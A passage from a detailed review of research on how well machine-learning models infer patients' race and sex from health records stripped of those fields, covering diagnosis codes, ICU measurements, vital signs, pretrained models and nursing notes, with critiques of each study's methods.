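| Exact match | 0.423 | 0.582 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.427 |
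| Hamming loss | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 |
| "Caucasian" correct | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| "African American" correct | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.798 | 0.792 |
| "Female" correct | 0.543 | 0.728 | 0.534 | 0.535 | 0.570 |

With 10,000 records, BCC/JRip predicted gender correctly for 72.8% of patients, 18.5 percentage points more than the baseline. Its gain on "Caucasian" was 0.4 points, well within the variation across the ten test parts (± 1.4 points). The scores for the three smallest groups changed by at most 0.1 points.

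The gain in gender accuracy is enough to explain nearly all of the improvement. A program that guessed "Caucasian" for everyone, as the baseline does, but got gender right 72.8% of the time would have a label-set accuracy of about 0.699, assuming its gender errors were unrelated to race. This figure is calculated from the published results and does not appear in the paper. BCC/JRip's accuracy was 0.702, which leaves only 0.003 for anything it learned about race.

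At 20,000 records, BCC/JRip lost even its gain on gender (0.535 against 0.534). The Hoeffding tree version still gained 3.6 points on gender but did worse than the baseline on both "Caucasian" and "African American".

BCC/JRip and the Hoeffding tree version were wrong more often than right when they labelled a patient African American. The baseline never assigns that label, so a program's accuracy on it exceeds the baseline's only if the program assigns it rightly more often than wrongly. In the sample of 20,000, BCC/JRip's accuracy was 0.3 points below the baseline's, so it wrongly labelled about 60 more patients African American than it rightly did. For the Hoeffding tree version, the difference was about 180.

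### Checking the baseline's other scores

Parachur Cotha and Sokolova compare six trained programs on eight scores in a table in the body of the paper, but put the baseline's results in an appendix. Without the baseline, a Hamming loss of 0.202 or an exact match of 0.411 is hard to judge. Readers can estimate the baseline's scores on both measures from the label accuracies at 20,000 records.

Answering "Caucasian, female" for every patient gives errors of 0.239, 0.199, 0.018, 0.007 and 0.015 for the five races and 0.466 for each gender. Their average, the Hamming loss, is about 0.201. BCC/JRip's reported loss is 0.202, so it was no better than this baseline.

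The baseline gets an exact match whenever the patient is a Caucasian woman. If gender and race were unrelated, its exact-match accuracy would be 0.761 × 0.534, or about 0.41, almost the same as BCC/JRip's 0.411. These two estimates were calculated here from the published accuracies.

The appendix gives a measured Hamming loss of 0.202 and exact match of 0.392, so BCC/JRip did beat the baseline on exact match at 20,000 records, by 1.9 percentage points. The measured exact match is lower than the estimate because gender and race are related in these records. Dividing 0.392 by 0.761 shows that 51.5% of the Caucasian patients were women, compared with about 59% of everyone else. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in 30-Day Hospital Readmissions Among US Adults*, which covers 467,324 hospital stays by people with diabetes, reports a similar pattern, with women accounting for 51.5% of white patients'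 stays and 61.1% of Black patients' stays.

The baseline had a lower ranking loss than BCC/JRip at both 10,000 and 20,000 records. At 10,000, its loss was 0.115, compared with 0.146 for BCC/JRip. At 20,000, its loss was between 0.125 and 0.216, depending on which multi-label method it ran in, compared with 0.228 for BCC/JRip. The abstract nevertheless recommends BCC/JRip partly for its low losses.

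Binary relevance with JRip had an exact match of 0.326 at 20,000 records, well below the baseline's, although it predicted the "male" and "female" labels correctly 54.5% of the time each. It must have labeled many patients as both or neither.

### Mistakes in the reported results

The paper's tables show that BCC/JRip had accuracies of 0.533, 0.702 and 0.569 on the three samples, but the abstract lists these as BR/JRip's results. BR/JRip scored 0.509 on the first 1,000 rows, below the baseline's 0.526, and 0.693 on 10,000. Both programs scored 0.569 on 20,000.

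The conclusion repeats the three figures as exact-match scores, but they are label-set accuracies. BCC/JRip's exact match was 0.582 on 10,000 records and 0.411 on 20,000. The conclusion therefore implies that the program identified both race and gender for 57% of the larger sample, when it did so for 41%.

Parachur Cotha and Sokolova also write that every model beat the baseline on all three samples, but most did not on the first 1,000 rows. In the single split of the 20,000 sample, the three JRip programs scored between 0.555 and 0.557, below the baseline's 0.565.

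### The unexplained fall between 10,000 and 20,000 records

Doubling the sample cut BCC/JRip's accuracy on gender from 72.8% to 53.5%, although more training data should help a classifier or at least not harm it. The drop is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 test predictions is only about one percentage point either way. Accuracy on the single split fell similarly, from 72.9% to 51.5%. The Hoeffding tree version's accuracy also fell, from 63.4% to 57.0%, so JRip is unlikely to be the cause.

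Parachur Cotha and Sokolova suggest that the data were inconsistent because most records belonged to one or two of the labels. This imbalance was equally present in both samples, and it affected race more than gender, which was split almost evenly.

A more likely cause is that the 10,000 records were not an ordinary random sample. They were 79.2% Caucasian, compared with 76.6% of the cleaned file. About 95% of random samples of that size would be between 75.8% and 77.4% Caucasian, and a difference of more than six standard errors would almost never happen by chance. The rows may have come from one stretch of the file, or some step in preparing them may have left a trace of gender in another column. The paper gives too little detail to tell. The public file does not identify hospitals or years, so we also cannot check whether some were over-represented.

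The sample of 20,000 is similar in make-up to the full file, so its results are the better guide to what these methods can recover from these records.

### Several stays by the same patient

The 101,766 stays belong to 71,518 patients, according to Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), who kept one stay per patient for their analysis in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*. Strack and colleagues had also kept only each patient's first stay, because repeated visits are not independent. They then removed stays that ended in death or a move to a hospice, which left 69,984 stays.

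Parachur Cotha and Sokolova started from all the stays and deleted the patient numbers, so one person's stays could end up in both the training and test sets. A program could therefore have got some patients' gender right by matching their records to another stay.

This leak probably did not produce the high scores at 10,000 records. Recognising a patient would reveal race as well as gender, but accuracy on race hardly changed. The leak should also grow with the size of a random sample, yet the scores fell at 20,000 records. If a patient has two stays and one is in the sample, the chance that the other is too is about 10% with 10,000 records and 20% with 20,000. The leak could still explain part of the small gains that remained at 20,000, where the Hoeffding tree version was only two points above the baseline on label-set accuracy.

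The mistake is easy to make with this file. The UCI Machine Learning Repository page where researchers download the records, *Diabetes 130-US Hospitals for Years 1999-2008* (2014), recommends no particular split and says that a standard one could be used. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, gives the size as about 100,000 patients, but that is the number of hospital stays.

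### What the experiment says about releasing data

Parachur Cotha and Sokolova proposed building such models into privacy-preserving data mining, which aims to analyse personal data without exposing the people in it. A data holder would use the models to assess the risk of identification for different groups of patients.

A snoop's gain over guessing is the useful measure of privacy risk. In the sample of 20,000, guessing "Caucasian, female" for everyone gets both race and gender right for 39.2% of patients, while the best program got both right for 42.8%. A snoop using the program would therefore be right about three or four more patients in every 100, but would not know which ones. In the sample of 10,000, the gain was 16 in 100, but the doubts about that sample make it a poor basis for a decision.

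The small gain does not show that deleting the two columns makes a file safe, because the programs were simple and had few clues to work with. Later experiments on richer records recovered much more. Label accuracy can also miss weak clues to race that AUC would pick up. Parachur Cotha and Sokolova did not report AUC or how many patients in each group the programs found, although they suggest computing the success rate for each group in future.

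The experiment also covers only attribute inference. To estimate re-identification risk, a data holder would need to know how many patients share the same age, diagnosis, race and gender, and how many of them an outsider could look up elsewhere.

### Later use of the data

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published, and Parachur Cotha and Sokolova do not seem to have carried out their plan to use the entire dataset. Researchers have used the Strack records heavily for other purposes, mostly keeping the race and gender columns so that they can compare groups. The survey of fairness datasets lists several papers that use the records for fair clustering, which sorts records into groups while keeping the mix of races or genders balanced in each. The developers of Fairlearn, a software package for measuring and reducing unfairness in models, prepared a simplified version,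 the *Diabetes 130-Hospitals Dataset*, for a 2021 tutorial.

The usual task is to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) used 73,988 of the stays to test ways of measuring a model's accuracy in small groups defined by combinations of race, age and gender. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), the readmission model had an AUC of 0.66, and its predicted risks differed from the actual rates by nearly the same amount for Black and White patients.

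That study put all of a patient's records in either the training data or the test data. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) did the same in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*. They withheld race from their readmission model and used it only to weight the training data and audit the results. Their changes to the model reduced the gap between races in predicted readmission rates from 0.206 to 0.124, but its AUC fell from 0.648 to 0.640 and a second fairness measure, which compares error rates, got worse.

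The 2015 experiment would be worth repeating with the same precaution. The file is free to download, includes patient numbers, and is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Repeating the experiment on all the stays, keeping each patient's stays together when splitting the data and reporting an AUC for each racial group, would show how well race can be inferred from these records.

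## Prediction experiments on diagnosis codes, laboratory series and vital signs

The 2015 programs received little information and could infer almost nothing about race from it. Later researchers had much richer data: lifetime lists of diagnosis codes, hourly measurements from intensive care, and vital signs from two kinds of device. Their classifiers distinguished racial groups clearly better than chance, and some of their tests help explain where the information about race comes from.

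### Fifteen thousand codes

Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018), in *RIDDLE*, wanted to fill in missing race entries for researchers whose data had no surnames or addresses. They pooled 1.65 million medical histories from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. Each history became a row of 15,122 zeros and ones marking which diagnosis codes, procedure codes, age and gender applied to the patient, but not when the codes were recorded. Each patient's race label was Other (53.2% of patients), White (18.7%), Hispanic (15.5%) or Black (12.6%).

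RIDDLE is a small neural network. It calculates 512 weighted sums of a patient's row, shrinks or removes the negative ones, calculates another 512 weighted sums from the results, and converts these into four probabilities that add up to 100%. Because it treats negative sums differently, a code's weight can depend on what else is in the record. For example, high blood pressure can count differently at age 30 than at 80. Logistic regression, a version of the points system described earlier, gives each code the same weight in every record.

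Kim and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to compare the network with logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees. They repeated the tests after randomly deleting 30% of all entries to imitate incomplete records.

| Program | Accuracy | AUC, averaged over groups | Accuracy with 30% of entries deleted | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Other" | 0.532 | 0.5 | 0.532 | none |
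| Logistic regression | 0.644 | 0.807 | 0.629 | 1 minute |
| Random forest | 0.629 | 0.799 | 0.610 | 144 minutes |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.634 | 0.793 | 0.616 | 16 minutes |
| RIDDLE | 0.668 | 0.833 | 0.643 | 58 minutes |

RIDDLE's accuracy was 13.6 percentage points higher than that of a program that always answers "Other". Logistic regression gained 11.2 points over the same baseline, so most of the information lies in codes that shift the prediction in the same direction regardless of what else the record contains. The averaged AUC weights each group by its size, so "Other" accounts for more than half of it, but the AUC was above 0.8 for each of the four groups.

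Deleting nearly a third of the entries lowered RIDDLE's accuracy by only 2.5 points. Many codes evidently carry overlapping information, so deleting some entries from a file before release would do little to hide race. Kim and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about privacy, writing that for race and ethnicity "simple exclusion is not sufficient".

### Which codes carried the signal

Kim and colleagues used DeepLIFT to find out which entries mattered. It compares the network's output for a patient with its output for an empty record, and gives each of the patient's entries a score for its share of the difference. They added up the scores over all patients and ranked the codes by how differently each one counted toward the four groups.

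Only three of the top ten codes describe a health problem: high blood pressure, unspecified abdominal pain and low back pain. The other seven record a reason for a visit:

- a laboratory examination;
- a routine check-up;
- HIV counselling;
- a screening mammogram;
- an "unspecified examination";
- an infant health check;
- a gynaecological examination.

The ranking favours common codes because the scores are sums over patients. Rarer diagnoses can be much stronger clues for the few people who have them. Sickle cell anaemia pointed to the Black and Hispanic categories, and Lyme disease pointed to White. Atrial fibrillation, coronary artery disease and prostate tumours also pointed to White. Kim and colleagues note that these are mostly diseases of old age, and suggest that differences in life expectancy explain the pattern.

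The visit codes are harder to interpret because they could reflect billing habits as well as who gets preventive care. If one of the two universities used the laboratory code more often and also treated more White patients, the code would help predict that a patient was White even if the patients themselves did not differ. Kim and colleagues shuffled patients from both cities together before splitting the data, so their tests cannot rule this out. Training in New York and testing in Chicago would have been a better check.

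More than half of the patients, who came from two hospitals in New York and Chicago, were labelled "Other", meaning neither White, Black nor Hispanic. So large a share is unlikely, and the category probably includes many people whose race nobody recorded. "Other" also had the lowest score of the four groups for nine of the top ten codes, which would fit patients with few codes of any kind. Some of RIDDLE's accuracy may therefore come from recognising records with few codes.

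The test conditions were also easier than real use. Kim and colleagues hid race completely at random, whereas hospitals omit it more often for some groups than others. RIDDLE was given each patient's gender, which was an important predictor, so the results do not apply directly to records that lack both race and gender.

### Hourly measurements from intensive care

In *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)* (2024, preprint 2023), Liao and Voldman tested what a model learns about patients when its training data doesn't state their sex or race. They used 38,766 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, each represented as a table of 108 variables over time, including laboratory results, vital signs and treatments.

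They first trained some models to predict from the first 48 hours whether the patient would die in hospital, and others to predict, 24 hours ahead, the patient's SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. They used three kinds of neural network and trained the SOFA models once on all the stays and once on patients with sepsis, which made nine models.

They then trained a probe on the internal values each model computed for a patient to predict sex, age and race. For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict the same attributes directly from the measurements. Finally, they ran the MIMIC models and probes on 126,448 eICU stays without retraining. The table gives AUCs, with the range across the nine models where there is one.

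| Attribute | Measurements, MIMIC | Models' internal values, MIMIC | Models' internal values, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.857 | 0.823–0.851 | 0.654–0.729 |
| Age (67 or over) | 0.876 | 0.845–0.869 | 0.722–0.786 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.833 | 0.767–0.810 | 0.709–0.767 |

The internal values were almost as predictive as the measurements. They could also be used to predict 15 other facts about patients' health, such as severe liver disease, for which every model's AUC in MIMIC was above 0.91.

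This is partly unsurprising, because these networks keep hundreds of numbers for each hour, enough to pass on much of a table of 108 measurements even if the task doesn't require it. Running the probe on an untrained network with random weights would show how much of the result comes from copying, but Liao and Voldman do not report that comparison.

Liao and Voldman's race result applies only to patients recorded as Black or White, because they excluded everyone else, nearly a quarter of the stays. Among the remaining patients, White outnumbered Black by almost eight to one, so always predicting White would be 89% accurate. Their classifier might not beat that accuracy, despite its AUC of 0.833.

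The models may have done worse in eICU because they relied on something peculiar to the Boston hospital, or because the eICU records contain fewer clues. Fewer clues explain at least part of the drop, because models that Liao and Voldman trained and tested within eICU had AUCs of 0.697 to 0.878 across the attributes, below the range within MIMIC. The paper's description of its methods does not specify whether two stays by the same patient could fall on both sides of the MIMIC split, which might let a model recognise patients. Recognising Boston patients could not have helped the models in the eICU test, because those data came from other hospitals.

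Liao and Voldman also gave their sepsis model the patients' sex, age, race and illnesses directly, and its SOFA predictions did not improve. They take this as further evidence that the measurements already contain this information. One would equally expect this result if these facts add nothing useful once a model has a patient's current laboratory results, so the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

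### Splitting sensitive information from the rest

Liao and Voldman's second aim was to build a model that separates sex, age and race from everything else. Their method, STEER, uses a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress a record into a short list of numbers and rebuild the record from that list. STEER divides the list into two parts, *b*, which is meant to hold the sensitive attribute, and *z*, which is meant to hold the rest. A hospital could then discard *b* and make clinical predictions from *z*.

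Training balances four goals:

1. The network must be able to rebuild the record from *b* and *z* together, while keeping the numbers close to a standard bell curve.
2. A small classifier must be able to predict the sensitive attribute from *b*.
3. *b* and *z* must be statistically independent. A second network tries to tell real pairs of *b* and *z* from pairs with the same values mixed at random, and the autoencoder learns to make that impossible.
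4. *z* must predict the SOFA score.

The training program maximises one combined score:

(β/T) × rebuilding − γ × dependence between *b* and *z* + α × prediction of the attribute − θ × error in the SOFA score

T is the length of the patient's record in hours, and developers choose the weights α, β, γ and θ. The goals compete, and in the first set of tests, raising θ from 1 to 5 improved the SOFA predictions but worsened those from *b*.

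The table shows the prediction error for patients with sepsis as root-mean-square error, a typical size of mistake in SOFA points that gives large mistakes extra weight.

| Attributes split off | SOFA error | Increase | AUC for the attribute from *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | | |
| Age | 1.73 | 2.4% | 0.841 |
| Sex | 1.75 | 3.6% | 0.817 |
| Race | 1.76 | 4.1% | 0.755 |
| All three, α = 0.5 | 1.90 | 12% | 0.75–0.76 |
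| All three, α = 5 | 2.91 | 72% | 0.76–0.80 |

Splitting off one attribute adds at most 0.07 points to the error, which is small compared with the change of at least 2 points that doctors look for when diagnosing sepsis. Splitting off all three adds more error, and requiring *b* to predict them well makes the model far less useful.

However, these scores do not show that the method protects anyone. Liao and Voldman measured how well *b* predicts sex, age and race, but a hospital would throw *b* away. Protection depends on how well a new probe could predict these attributes from *z*, and the main text reports no such test. The third training goal pushes sensitive information out of *z*, but it is not guaranteed to succeed. Sex affects many of the same blood tests that indicate kidney or liver failure, so a *z* that predicts organ failure well may still reveal sex.

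Thakur, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention*, tested whether models trained on scrambled measurements still revealed patients' gender. They cut each signal, such as heart rate, into short stretches and transformed each stretch with either a random matrix or a random quantum circuit, which the data holder would keep secret. They trained models on both the original and the scrambled data to predict death or respiratory failure, and then probed both sets of models for gender.

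| Database | Loss on the clinical task, quantum circuit | Loss on gender, quantum circuit | Loss on the clinical task, random matrix | Loss on gender, random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 3.5% | 20.1% | 15.3% | 23.5% |
| PhysioNet 2012 | 5.1% | 22.7% | 22.4% | 28.2% |
| eICU | 2.1% | 23.1% | 12.5% | 31.1% |

The losses are relative to the same models' scores on the original data. The quantum version clearly had the better tradeoff, losing a few percent on the clinical task while lowering the gender prediction score by about a fifth. Predictions of ethnicity, which Thakur and colleagues tested only in eICU, also got worse. But a drop of a fifth is modest protection, since it would turn an AUC of 0.80 into 0.64, which is still better than guessing. The probe was also the simplest kind, a single layer of weights, and a more flexible one might recover more.

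### Race from four vital signs

Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, used even less of the record: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen level during the first 24 hours of an eICU stay. They selected 10,763 patients with complete data, including readings from an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery that staff use mainly for very ill patients. The sample is therefore only about 5% of eICU stays and probably sicker than the rest.

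Black and White patients in intensive care differ in age and in the illnesses that bring them there, and a classifier could use those differences to infer race. To prevent this, Velichkovska and colleagues built matched groups of equal size, with similar admission diagnoses, gender, age and severity of illness. The table shows the AUC of four classifiers on each pair of groups. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

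| Classifier | Black or White (844 each) | Hispanic or White (392 each) | Hispanic or Black (222 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Random forest | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| XGBoost, tuned settings | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The scores for Black and White patients varied by about 0.03 between test rounds, and those for the smaller groups by up to 0.08. The matching allowed ages to differ by up to five years, and the typical White patient was still about four years older than the typical Black patient. Velichkovska and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 1,064 patients with exactly matched ages and got an AUC of 0.78, so age does not explain the result.

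They describe the tuned model as classifying two in three patients correctly. That accuracy would be of little use for identifying individual patients' race. Before matching, Black patients made up about a tenth of the Black and White patients. If the model correctly classified two thirds of each group, only about 19% of the patients it flagged as Black would be recorded as Black.

### Tracing the signal to the oximeter

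Hospitals measure blood oxygen either with a pulse oximeter or in a blood sample from an arterial line. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines light through the skin and estimates the oxygen level from how much light the blood absorbs, so skin pigment can distort the estimate. Skin colour does not affect the blood sample measurement. Velichkovska and colleagues compared the two methods, and also compared blood pressure readings from an arm cuff and from the arterial line. The AUCs below are from the tuned XGBoost model for Black and White patients.

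| Data given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| All four vital signs | 0.74 |
| Oxygen from the pulse oximeter, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.72 |
| Oxygen from the arterial line, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.60 |
| Blood pressure from the cuff, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.64 |
| Blood pressure from the arterial line, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.63 |
| Arterial-line readings only | 0.64 |
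| How often staff took each measurement | 0.57 |

Oximeter readings made the biggest difference. The typical reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, although oxygen saturation in arterial samples was almost the same (97.6% and 97.4%). An oximeter that reads slightly high for Black patients would produce this pattern.

Velichkovska and colleagues argue that oximetry does not fully explain their findings, since the classifier still scored 0.64 with readings from the arterial line alone. But it did almost as well with the oximeter and two other vital signs as with all the inputs (0.72 against 0.74), and that gap is smaller than the variation between test rounds. The oximeter seems to supply most of the usable signal when it is available, though a weaker signal remains without it.

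The results varied by illness. The AUC was 0.71 for patients with sepsis, 0.69 for those with acute kidney failure, 0.60 for those with high blood pressure and 0.50, the same as guessing, for those with heart failure. Skin pigment distorts an oximeter's readings whether or not the patient has heart failure, so if device error were the main source of the signal, the model should have done better than chance in that group too. The heart-failure group may have been too small to learn from, or the disease may disturb vital signs so much that it hides a difference of one percentage point.

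The results from logistic regression, the simplest classifier, are another reason for caution. Its AUC was 0.73 with the oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate, but only 0.61 with all the vital signs. With 1,688 patients, the additional vital signs probably added more noise than signal.

The study also did not match patients by hospital, although the records come from 208 hospitals. If Black patients were concentrated in hospitals with a particular brand of oximeter, the classifier could partly have been picking up differences between devices. Matching within hospitals would test this, but it would leave even fewer patients.

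### Why structured records reveal race and sex

Records could reveal a patient's group for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different test.

| Source | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Disease rates | Sickle cell disease is commoner in Black patients | Predict from diagnoses alone, or compare patients with the same diagnosis |
| Device error | Oximeters read high on dark skin | Replace the device with a more direct measurement |
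| Care practices | Nurses might check some patients more often | Predict from the timing of measurements and ignore their values |
| Access to care | Some groups have fewer check-ups | Compare patients with the same insurance and number of visits |
| Physiology | Haemoglobin is lower in women | Use direct measurements in patients matched for illness and treatment |

Differences in disease rates are the most obvious source of information about sex and race, and for sex they can be conclusive. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (2022) reports that no male patient in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database, had a pregnancy diagnosis. Disease rates are weaker evidence of race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) predicted race from the diagnoses attached to chest X-rays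 with AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.61. Adding age, sex and body build raised the AUC to about 0.65. Models predicted race far more accurately from the X-ray images than from any of the records discussed here, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. RIDDLE's predictions were much better than those from the X-ray diagnoses because it combined thousands of codes, but many of its most predictive codes were not for diseases.

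The oximeter comparison is the clearest evidence for any single data source, because the two devices measured oxygen saturation in the same patients. It does not apply to predicting sex or to records without oximetry.

The timing test found little sign that care practices matter (AUC 0.57). However, intensive care staff measure everyone's vital signs around the clock, which leaves little room for differences. Decisions that leave doctors more discretion may reveal more. Kim and colleagues cite research in which doctors referred African American patients for heart catheterisation less often than White patients, a difference that would appear in the record's procedure codes.

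None of these studies tested access to care directly, and RIDDLE's visit codes could equally reflect billing habits. Kim and colleagues list uneven access to preventive care, occupation, lifestyle and genetic variation as possible explanations, but they don't try to separate them.

Physiology is the most natural explanation for why sex can be predicted from clinical data. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* reports an AUC of 0.947 for predicting sex from a standard 12-lead electrocardiogram and 0.807 from a single lead. For blood type, which has no known effect on the heartbeat, the AUC was 0.501, about chance level. This suggests that the method does not find patterns where there are none.

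Apparent physiological differences between races often reflect more specific factors. Doctors have long used separate formulas for different races when judging lung function. Shah and Patel (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, used data on 159,893 people to look for the factors behind the differences between groups, and built equations from those factors instead of race. When they applied the equations to Asian and Hispanic people from outside the original data, the average errors were 19.3% and 35.6% lower, respectively, than with race-specific models. A classifier that predicts race from lung measurements may likewise be detecting one of these factors.

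A racial difference in vital signs can also have several sources at once. High blood pressure is more common among Black Americans, but a high reading may reflect inherited risk, stress, diet, or a prescription that the patient could not afford. An arterial line avoids the error of the cuff, but its readings may still reflect any of these. The AUC of 0.64 from arterial readings therefore shows that some racial signal remains after the skin-colour problem is removed, but not whether that signal is biological.

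Liao and Voldman did not investigate which measurements their models relied on, and physiology alone does not easily explain their results. If the sex signal came only from differences between male and female bodies, it should carry over well between hospitals, yet it fell further in eICU than the race signal did. What laboratories measure, how often, and how the database stores the results probably also matter.

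### Models pretrained on coded records

Since about 2020, researchers have increasingly trained one large model, called a foundation model, on many patients' coded histories and then adapted it to different tasks. They typically train it to predict hidden codes from the rest of a patient's history, or to predict the next code. To do this well, the model must learn which conditions tend to occur together and in whom.

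Many models trained on medical codes do not need to infer race or gender because they receive both as inputs. *General Demographic Foundation Models for Enhancing Predictive Performance Across Diseases and Populations* (2025) notes that some developers combine demographic data with the codes, while others leave it out. ETHOS, the model in *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (2024), receives both race and gender. If a probe found race in such a model, it would show only that the model had retained its input. However, race was recorded as "Unknown" for 36% of the 267,773 patients, and for them the model would have to infer it from other information.

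In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) examined the inner workings of a model without those fields. They trained a small network on 5.1 million diagnoses of 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a British research study. The input was dated diagnosis codes and each person's birth and death. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal values into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at a time. They catalogued 7,712 of these components, which they call features. Some correspond to a single diagnosis, and others to groups of patients or to quirks in how the data were recorded.

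A feature in the model might be active mostly in women because it responds to diagnoses that are more common in women. To check for this, Antal and colleagues calculate how much of the feature's activity would be in women based on the mix of diagnoses alone, then compare that with the observed share. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of a feature's activity comes from breast cancer codes, where 99% of patients are women, and 40% from asthma codes, where 55% are. The diagnoses alone predict that 81% of the activity will be in women (0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.55). An observed share of 82% would mean the feature carries almost no information about sex beyond the two diagnoses, while 98% would mean the model has picked up sex from elsewhere in the patient's history.

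Applied to race, this comparison could show how much of what a model encodes comes from differences in disease rates. It would not separate the effects of access to care from those of billing habits, because both affect which codes enter a record.

Privacy tests on pretrained models have concentrated on diagnoses instead of race or sex. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model trained on MIMIC-IV predicts stigmatised conditions. From basic facts such as age and sex alone, the model had an AUC of 0.55 for infectious diseases and 0.62 for substance abuse. With the first 50 codes of the patient's record, these rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Basic demographic facts are thus a poor guide to any one diagnosis. RIDDLE's results showed the converse, that a single diagnosis is usually a poor guide to race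 and that prediction is possible only from many codes together.

Accurate predictions like these can come from general medical knowledge or from memorising particular patients. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) tested another model of coded records for memorisation and found that it did not reliably reconstruct individual patients' histories. But a model can infer race and sex even for patients who were never in its training data. Repeating Liao and Voldman's probe on a model pretrained without those fields would measure how well it can do so, though nobody appears to have published the result for race.

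## Prediction experiments on doctors' notes and language models

Codes come from fixed lists and vital signs from machines, but the person writing a note chooses what to mention and how to phrase it, so notes could contain clues to race that the rest of the record lacks. An early attempt to predict race from notes in MIMIC distinguished White patients from everyone else with an AUC of only 0.62, although the same program predicted age and gender easily. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, attributed the low AUC to the "everyone else" category, which combined very different groups. They compared only Black and White patients and reached an AUC of 0.83.

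### Deleting race from nursing notes

Adam and colleagues used nurses' notes from two hospitals. The Boston hospital whose records make up the MIMIC database supplied 668,768 notes on 28,032 patients, 10% of them Black. Columbia University Medical Center in New York supplied 3.55 million notes on 29,807 patients, 20% of them Black.

The researchers first trained a classifier on the unedited notes and read through the words with the largest weights to find those that name a race. They then deleted "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White" from the notes. The New York notes still contained identifying details, so they also deleted telephone area codes, neighbourhoods such as Harlem and the names of some hospitals from those notes.

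The edited notes still contained strong clues to race. "Russian" remained in both sets, and "kosher", "Hebrew" and "Baptist" remained in New York's. The word that pointed most strongly to Black patients in Boston was "Mongolian", with more than six times the weight of the next word. It almost certainly comes from "Mongolian spot", an old name for a bluish birthmark common in babies with dark skin, and a fifth of the Boston patients were newborns in intensive care. The edited notes for some of those babies therefore still came close to stating their race.

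### How well the models still did

Adam and colleagues pooled all the notes on each patient, counted the words, and trained logistic regression and XGBoost on the counts. A combination of the two did best. The table shows the combination's average AUC over ten random splits of the patients into training and test sets.

| Patients and notes tested | Boston | New York |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.83 | 0.78 |
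| Patients with diabetes | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Patients with high blood pressure | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Patients with obesity | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Newborn intensive care | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| All patients, common skin words deleted | 0.76 | not reported |
| All patients, 25 strongest words for each race deleted | 0.73 | not reported |

The models did almost as well among patients who all had diabetes or high blood pressure, so differences in the rates of those two diseases explain little of the result. Deleting the 50 most predictive words removed less than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The rest of the signal is spread across many less predictive words, as it was across RIDDLE's diagnosis codes.

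A program with an AUC of 0.83 still cannot reliably identify a particular patient's race. If the scores of Black and White patients follow bell curves of equal width, the program can classify about 75% of each group correctly. In Boston, only about a quarter of the patients it flagged as Black would be Black. In New York, where the AUC is lower but a larger share of patients are Black, about 38% would be.

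### The words that pointed to race

| Kind of clue | Pointed to Black patients | Pointed to White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle, asthma, hypertension | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Skin | Mongolian | reddened, pale, ecchymotic (bruised) |
| Religion, language and family | Baptist, Bible, "members" (as in "family members") | Russian, kosher, Hebrew, husband |

Some of the illness words reflect differences in disease rates. The skin words are harder to explain, because bruising and redness matter in any patient. Both are less visible on dark skin, where staff may be less trained to recognise them. If nurses miss early skin damage in Black patients, those patients face a higher risk of pressure sores. Adam and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that word counts cannot confirm it. Having a second nurse examine the same patients would test it directly.

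Social history also contains clues to race. The word "husband" pointed to White patients, partly because more of the White women were married. But even among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, and "family members" for 14% and 22% respectively.

The notes also differ in how staff described patients. In Boston, the word "difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients. Some of these uses are technical, since a "difficult stick" is a patient whose veins are hard to reach with a needle. In New York, nurses used "demanding" in notes on 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. That ratio is troubling, but a word this rare can't help a classifier much. The comparison also doesn't adjust for length of stay, and patients who stay longer have more notes in which the word could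 appear.

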